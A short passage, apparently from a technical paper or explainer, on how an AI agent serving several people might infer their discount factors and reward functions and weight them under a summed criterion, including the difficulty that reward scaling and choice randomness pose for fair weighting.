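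They would disagree if the wait were longer. With five steps in the waiting room, waiting is worth 5.9 to the first person, who takes the 6, and 8.1 to the second, who still waits. Observing people in several environments can therefore help, if their reward functions stay the same. A designer could also limit the possible reward functions, such as by assuming that people care only about the money.

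The distinction matters to an agent that serves both people, because impatient principals lose influence under the summed criterion. If the agent mistook the first person for the second, it would reduce the influence of someone who is actually patient.

Knowing the principals' discount factors would not determine how to weight their rewards. Doubling all of a person's rewards changes none of their best choices, but it doubles their influence on the sum. If people act partly at random, an observer can measure their rewards relative to λ, the randomness of their choices. Using this scale to set the weights would give more influence to people who choose more consistently, which is hard to justify.
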